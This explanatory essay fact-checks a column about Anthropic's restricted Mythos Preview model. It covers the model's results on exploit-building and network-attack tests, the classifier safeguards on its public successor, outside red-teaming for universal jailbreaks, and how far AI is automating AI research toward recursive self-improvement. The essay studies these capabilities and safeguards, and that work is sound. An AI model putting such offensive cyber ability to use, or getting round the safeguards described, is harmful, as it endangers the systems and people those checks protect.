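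Officials saw more than the public did. By May the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

### What the tests found

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. One test was CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks. In each task, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description of it. In another test, the models had to turn crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits.

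The most useful independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It ran "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and two longer simulations. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The results are from the system card, Carlini and colleagues, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covered a later round of testing in May.

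| Test | Tester | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Anthropic | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
| Firefox exploits | Anthropic | 181 successes | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Expert capture-the-flag | AISI | 73% | No model could do these before April 2025 |
| The Last Ones, April | AISI | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps |
| The Last Ones, May | AISI | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
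| Cooling Tower, May | AISI | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | No other model finished |

CyberGym is the weakest evidence in the table. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had published with a later model. The revision cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, so Mythos Preview was already near the highest achievable score and the benchmark could hardly show how much better it was.

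The Firefox result is a far larger jump, from almost never succeeding to succeeding routinely. But Anthropic had removed some of the browser's normal defences for the test, and nearly every success used the same two flaws, both since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

AISI's simulations are closer to a real attack because the model has to string many steps together, but they are still easier than most real targets. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

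The improvement between April and May came from a newer version of the model. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this explains why some people saw no difference between the two companies' models. Glasswing's members received the finished version. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's model completed six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed three of ten. This also suggests that Anthropic's model is better, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

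### Was the danger exaggerated?

Anthropic had claimed that the model could both find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits, two skills an attacker needs. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two skills separately.

The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

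It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model would explain the increase, but so could spending. Anthropic had just given companies up to $100 million of free usage to search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

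Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the second explanation. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, took this objection further. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models that anyone can download for free could recover much of the analysis behind Anthropic's showcase discoveries. If so, attackers already had part of what Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic's critics repeated the finding widely.

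But Fort's test was much easier than the original task. The models received the relevant pieces of code, a description of the flaw to look for, and hints, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed out that the small models identified all 18 flawed samples but reported flaws in 12 of 18 samples that had none.

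A false-alarm rate of two in three would make such a model nearly useless for searching a large program. If one piece of code in a hundred contained a flaw, the model would flag that piece and about 66 of the 99 sound ones, so a person would have to check 67 reports to find one real flaw. Epoch AI does credit Mythos Preview with a low false-alarm rate, among other advantages, partly because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real.

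Even if Fort is right about finding flaws, his objection doesn't address Anthropic's main reason for the restriction. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote that they worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks. They wrote this in May, after the criticism, but Anthropic had already included the Firefox result in its April material, which counts against the suspicion that its emphasis had changed. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Fort's report and a similar one both allow that the model may have an advantage in building exploits, although they predict that it will shrink.

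In Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an unnamed member of Project Glasswing also accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The member said it was wrong to suggest that someone could send the model to hack critical systems with a single command, and described the model as one that does coding tasks better than the last generation. AISI's results partly support this, since they show the model breaking into undefended networks but leave open what it could do against critical systems with proper defences. Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. It added that Mozilla had fixed 271 problems in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Those numbers show that the project was useful, but they have the same ambiguity about spending.

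### Other reasons to restrict it

Anthropic also gained from the announcement. A company that builds something frightening and then holds it back looks both powerful and responsible, and Anthropic was about to raise money. The unnamed Glasswing member made this complaint too. But the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show whether its stated reason was true. If the restriction had been only marketing, outside testers should have found an ordinary model, but they found one well ahead of the trend in the skill that mattered most.

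Anthropic's shortage of computing power would have been another reason to limit access. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) a customer sent and $125 per million the model generated. White House officials worried that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve government users, according to Platformer, though Anthropic denied it.

The capacity shortage may have made the decision easier, but it doesn't explain the restrictions well. A company short of capacity can raise prices or limit how much each customer uses, as Anthropic did with usage when it released a public model in June. A shortage alone would not have required Anthropic to choose customers for their role in critical software or restrict them to using the model for cybersecurity.

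The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Anthropic chose which organisations to protect first, and its launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, three of which (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also resell Claude. Hospitals and small software companies were not included at the start.

Anthropic could answer that repairing Windows, Linux or a web browser protects everyone who uses it, including the hospital. It invited maintainers of open-source software to apply, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. In early June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Platformer had reported in May that the White House opposed, for security reasons, an earlier plan to expand from about 50 companies to 120. By then Anthropic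 was no longer deciding alone who got access, but the organisations left out still had no say.

### What OpenAI chose

The column was right in April that no regulator had forced Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic could have sold the model without breaking the law or its own written rules.

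OpenAI had already chosen differently from Anthropic when the column warned that others might. On April 14 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing public model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to extend its security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, giving the most permissive model to vetted specialists first. It wrote that it was not right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", apparently referring to Glasswing. OpenAI also checks who its users are, but aims to use automatic tests such as proof of identity. Willison (2026), who found the announcement hard to follow, noted that applicants could verify themselves with a photo of a government identity document.

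About a week before the column, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the general public. Recent tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI described three levels of access:

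- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, which block requests for working exploits.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software.
- A small group protecting critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attacks on their own systems.

OpenAI meant the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. OpenAI was therefore restricting what the model would do for each user, whereas in April Anthropic restricted who could use its model at all.

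This doesn't show that OpenAI was reckless, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was less capable than the finished Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. We can't infer from the release of a weaker model with safeguards what a stronger one without them would have done, though some sceptics argue that the fear of Mythos was misplaced because GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. It isn't certain that OpenAI would have sold a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but it wrote on April 14 that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for "upcoming more powerful models", which suggests that it would have.

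Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was also unusual. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz could name only one earlier model that was at first kept entirely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. He called that delay a general precaution about a model that proved harmless, and thought the case for withholding Mythos was much stronger.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, but only to vetted organisations.

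| Date (2026) | Model or change | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Early June | Expansion of Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Members of Project Glasswing |
| October 6 | Expanded Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply, at three levels of access |
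| By December | Fable 5.2 | The public, with safeguards |
| By December | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, an older, less capable model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless questions, but it reported that they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

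Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, AISI made some progress towards one in a short period of testing, and Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

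The release came nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented this as a sharp turn, from a model for which no existing safeguards were good enough to a public version in under three months. The change came sooner than most readers of the April announcement would have guessed, but Anthropic had said it was coming. The sentence in that announcement that begins "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" goes on to state the goal of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" once Anthropic had better safeguards. Anthropic also planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

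The public release was interrupted when a federal order of June 12 led Anthropic to suspend both new models. The White House lifted its restrictions on June 30. That same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a preview, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). VandeHei and Allen's remark that no regulator was involved was out of date within seven weeks.

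VandeHei and Allen's statement that Anthropic "doesn't plan to release" Mythos Preview was literally correct, since Anthropic never sold that model to the general public and replaced it with Mythos 5. But they left out the other half of Anthropic's sentence, and in their opening list they wrote more bluntly that the maker "won't release it to the public". A reader would reasonably have concluded that the public would not get a model this powerful, which was wrong by June.

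Anthropic still doesn't let the public use these models for hacking without the usual blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the version for vetted organisations and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. That model is much more capable than Mythos Preview, which caused the alarm. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Anthropic scored Mythos Preview at 29.2% in June and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% by December, although it may have changed the tasks in between. Anthropic protected the public from Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April by not releasing the model publicly, but by December anyone could pay to use a stronger one, and the protection depended on the classifiers.

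## What it means that AI writes the code

When the column appeared, Claude was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, while people decided what to build and whether the result was good enough. VandeHei and Allen describe this as "AI is now building AI". That phrase could also mean much more, such as that AI runs AI research or improves itself without people. Their evidence is three statements about who writes code and two about future dates.

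### Where the statements came from

In late January, Boris Cherny wrote on X, in a reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that Claude had produced all of his own code for more than two months, including 49 changes he had submitted in the previous two days. He put the figure for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", the part the column quotes. But an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). That lower figure had been public for three months when VandeHei and Allen used Cherny's.

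The OpenAI researcher seems to be the person behind Roon, a popular pseudonymous account on X. When asked what percentage of his coding AI did, he replied, "100%, I don't write code anymore." VandeHei and Allen write that "the same pattern holds at OpenAI", but the researcher was describing only his own work.

Anthropic's slogan "We build Claude with Claude" doesn't specify how much of the code Claude writes, and would be true even if it wrote only a tenth. Mike Krieger, who heads Anthropic's Labs group, went further and claimed that Claude is essentially writing itself, according to ITPro. But in his example, he submitted the changes and Claude criticised them.

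The other two statements are about the future. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The column calls this researcher "fully autonomous", but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a system that works "under human supervision". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan predicted in a December 2025 interview with the Guardian that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. If that decision was still ahead in April, AI was not yet building itself.

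### Five claims in one phrase

"AI is building AI" can mean at least five things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Claim | Supported in April 2026? | Supported in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI types most of the code | Yes at Anthropic; for OpenAI, the column had one researcher's word | Yes at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI |
| Engineers produce more | Probably, but mostly on their own estimates | Yes, though by much less than counts of code suggest |
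| Research goes faster | Somewhat; Anthropic put the gain well short of a doubling | Yes, perhaps twice as fast at Anthropic, on evidence that is mostly secret |
| AI chooses and runs the research | Only in narrow demonstrations | It runs many experiments well, but people still choose the direction |
| AI improves itself without human direction | No | No |

Each claim can be true even if the one below it is false. If Claude writes all of an engineer's code, but she spends as long checking it as she once spent typing her own, she produces no more than before. A team can also produce far more software without learning anything new about how to train a model.

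### How much more engineers produce

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives better figures. It reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Executives' estimates of 90% or more are higher, the article explains, because they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that go into production. The 80% figure is also conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

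Elsewhere, AI wrote a much smaller share of code. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of his company's code, and a study in the journal *Science* found that it wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. AI may need more lines to do the same job. Engineers also use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them,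 so Anthropic did not save four years of an engineer's time.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. That is a smaller increase than the one measured in lines of code, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower still.

There are good reasons to doubt such estimates. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported in February that in a later trial, between 30% and 50% of developers admitted withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely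 understated its benefit.

METR then ran a survey, published in May (METR, 2026). Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the earlier trial had been.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at what reached users rather than relying on what programmers believed, in research that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Finished software also needs design, testing and a decision to release it, and none of those had sped up as much. The ratio may not apply to a research laboratory, which doesn't exist to release applications,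 but research has similar steps that faster coding doesn't speed up.

### Why all the code need not mean twice the research

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and people spend four of them writing and checking code. AI then starts writing all the code, and people only review it.

| Stage | Without AI | AI writes all the code | Instant, faultless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question and designing experiments | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
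| Writing and checking code | 4 weeks | 1 week | 0 weeks |
| Running experiments | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Interpreting the results | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Research speed | 1 | 1.43 | 1.67 |

When AI goes from writing none of the project's code to writing all of it, and coding becomes four times as fast, the project goes only 43% faster. Even if the code were perfect and took no time to write, the project could go at most 67% faster. The steps that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit, since people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

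The table leaves out one benefit, which is that researchers with cheap code will use more of it and try experiments that they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect in July with a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

The exponents reflect Kwa's assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on code. If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Kwa also varied how easily code could substitute for other work, and the result stayed close to 2.8 within the range he found plausible.

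Research also needs computing power for experiments, so research speeds up by less than the 2.8-fold gain in what each researcher does. Kwa used a rule suggested by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed grows with human effort to the power 0.55. Applied to the 2.8-fold gain, the rule implies that the eightfold increase in code makes research about 1.8 times as fast, before any allowance for padding.

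Padding in AI-written code could lower the estimate much further. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa took a middle value of 1.83 and assumed that AI helps less with the code that matters most. His lowest result was then 1.84 times the output per researcher, which makes research about 1.4 times as fast under the same rule. He also lists reasons the answer could be higher, such as his model's assumption that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

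### How much faster the research goes

The best public evidence in April was Anthropic's statement in the Mythos Preview system card that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa's estimate from the code figures is compatible with that.

Models were improving faster by then, but that alone doesn't show that AI was the reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published two weeks before the column, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. Epoch AI credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People developed that technique, and it could have produced the same acceleration even if they had written all the code themselves.

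The evidence became much stronger in November, when METR published an outside assessment of research at Anthropic. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the assessment's numbers.

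The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

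METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but called that estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica considered the central finding significant despite these limits, but noted that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

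Doubling the pace of overall progress would require much more than doubling what each researcher can do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of the progress in AI comes from using more computing power for training, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. For overall progress to double, better methods must therefore arrive roughly two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times.

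Cotra estimates that doubling research speed would take a speed-up of about ten times, because the easiest discoveries go first and each new one takes more work. Her figure is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report, up from four in the March poll. Kwa's rule would require only about 3.5 times. The two estimates differ because their models make different assumptions, and public data can't yet show which is closer to the truth.

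OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. In September it reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but said overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures. In November, its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added measures of agent use, researchers' time and model capability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were each using as much as $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. That figure measures spending, so it doesn't show how much of the work was useful.

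### Who chooses the research

AI does best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic has each new model make the same small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program was, so they don't translate into faster training of real models, but they do show how quickly Claude overtook people at this kind of work.

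METR measures the same trend with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Anthropic, its models' time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, and the doubling time shortened from seven months to about four. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. After adding much longer tasks in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but increasingly hard to measure.

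The results were worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code. This kind of training is much harder for a skill like choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to appear.

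Task lengths from benchmarks may also overstate what agents do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks completed 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, which real research tasks often lack. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They scored 79% on monitoring training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

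Those figures are useful context for OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so an agent can meet it and still fail more than half of the shorter tasks.

In April, Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended project from start to finish. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.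 The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make better research decisions than people. Its staff picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at spotting mistakes, but letting it always overrule researchers would have replaced many of their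 good decisions with worse ones.

Anthropic argues that this weakness in judgement may matter less than it seems, because major ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work that moves the field forward without having good research taste, and people could spend their time on the small part that needs it. This is a reasonable argument for faster research, and METR's assessment supports it. Anthropic also concedes that people would still choose the direction, so the argument can't show that AI is building AI by itself.

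### Self-improvement without people

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human direction. It matters more than an ordinary productivity gain because its effects could compound. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The intervals are then 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on. Their total never exceeds 48 months, however many generations follow, so progress would become extremely fast within four years unless something stopped it. But if each generation is also harder to improve than the last, the extra difficulty could cancel the gain and keep the interval at 12 months.

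Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would arrive within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes that nothing gets in the way. A shortage of computing power could slow progress, since AI can propose experiments faster than chips can run them. Anthropic also considers it possible that research judgement won't improve with more data and computing power, though it thinks a stall is unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off yet. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

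No company says it has reached this point. Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet", and added that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. METR, an outside group, also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

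VandeHei and Allen's opening line, that the models "are now building themselves", was therefore wrong in April and is still wrong in December. But the gap between that claim and reality has shrunk much faster than many experts expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The column's claim was badly worded, but a reader who took it as a warning about the direction of AI development would have been better prepared for November than one who trusted Greenblatt's forecast.

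### Why outsiders rely on the companies

Anyone can measure how well a public model writes code, but outsiders can't measure how much code it writes at Anthropic, or how much faster research goes there, without the company's private code, staff records and experiments. Companies also have their most advanced models for weeks or months before anyone else can test them. Mowshowitz points out that a sceptic looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic holds.

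The companies have reasons to overstate some figures and understate others. A high share of AI-written code is good advertising for a company that earns much of its money from coding tools. A high estimate of research speed is less welcome because it brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which counts a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI as "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on her reading of METR's assessment.

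Anthropic described the speed-up from AI differently in public and in private. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

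Outside reviewers had less information earlier in the year. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate for that conclusion, but agreed with it for other reasons. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The public had this kind of data when VandeHei and Allen wrote that AI was building AI.

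METR's November assessment was a large improvement, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

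Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment, but one of its team members received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. OpenAI released some of its pretraining data in November, but no outside group has published a comparable study of research speed at the company. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

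## How the transparency score fell from 58 to 40

AI companies mostly choose for themselves what to publish about their models, and the column's fourth premise is that they now publish less. VandeHei and Allen's main evidence is that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Both averages are accurate, but about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies scored in both editions lost about 6 points on average, and most of the questions changed between editions.

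A foundation model is an AI model, such as Claude or GPT, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They announced the latest results on December 9, 2025, in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford's separate AI Index Report repeated the averages in April 2026.

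The researchers assessed each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, which for Anthropic was Claude 4. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eleven months later, so the index does not measure how much the company disclosed about that model.

### One point per question

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe a process that took about a year. The team calls the 100 questions indicators, and each is worth one point:

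- 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including training data, human labour, computing power, energy and money.
- 30 model indicators cover the model's design, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company releases it.
- 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what rules the company sets, and how it handles misuse and security incidents.

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven agreed. The team itself wrote reports on six other companies, using only what those companies had published.

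Two researchers then separately scored each company on each indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to the answers. Their replies raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's final score is the number of indicators it satisfied.

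The "data size" indicator is a typical example. To earn the point, a company must state how much of each type of data it used in training, to one significant figure, such as "3 trillion tokens of text, 1 million images and 500,000 hours of audio". Anthropic replied that this information was proprietary and scored zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which gives the company's answers and the reasons for each score.

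Companies receive no partial credit on an indicator. To earn the point for basic properties, a company must disclose its model's input and output types, components, size and architecture. Anthropic disclosed the input and output types but not the size or architecture, so it scored zero. It argued that the researchers should either award the point or split the indicator into parts.

### The thirteen scores

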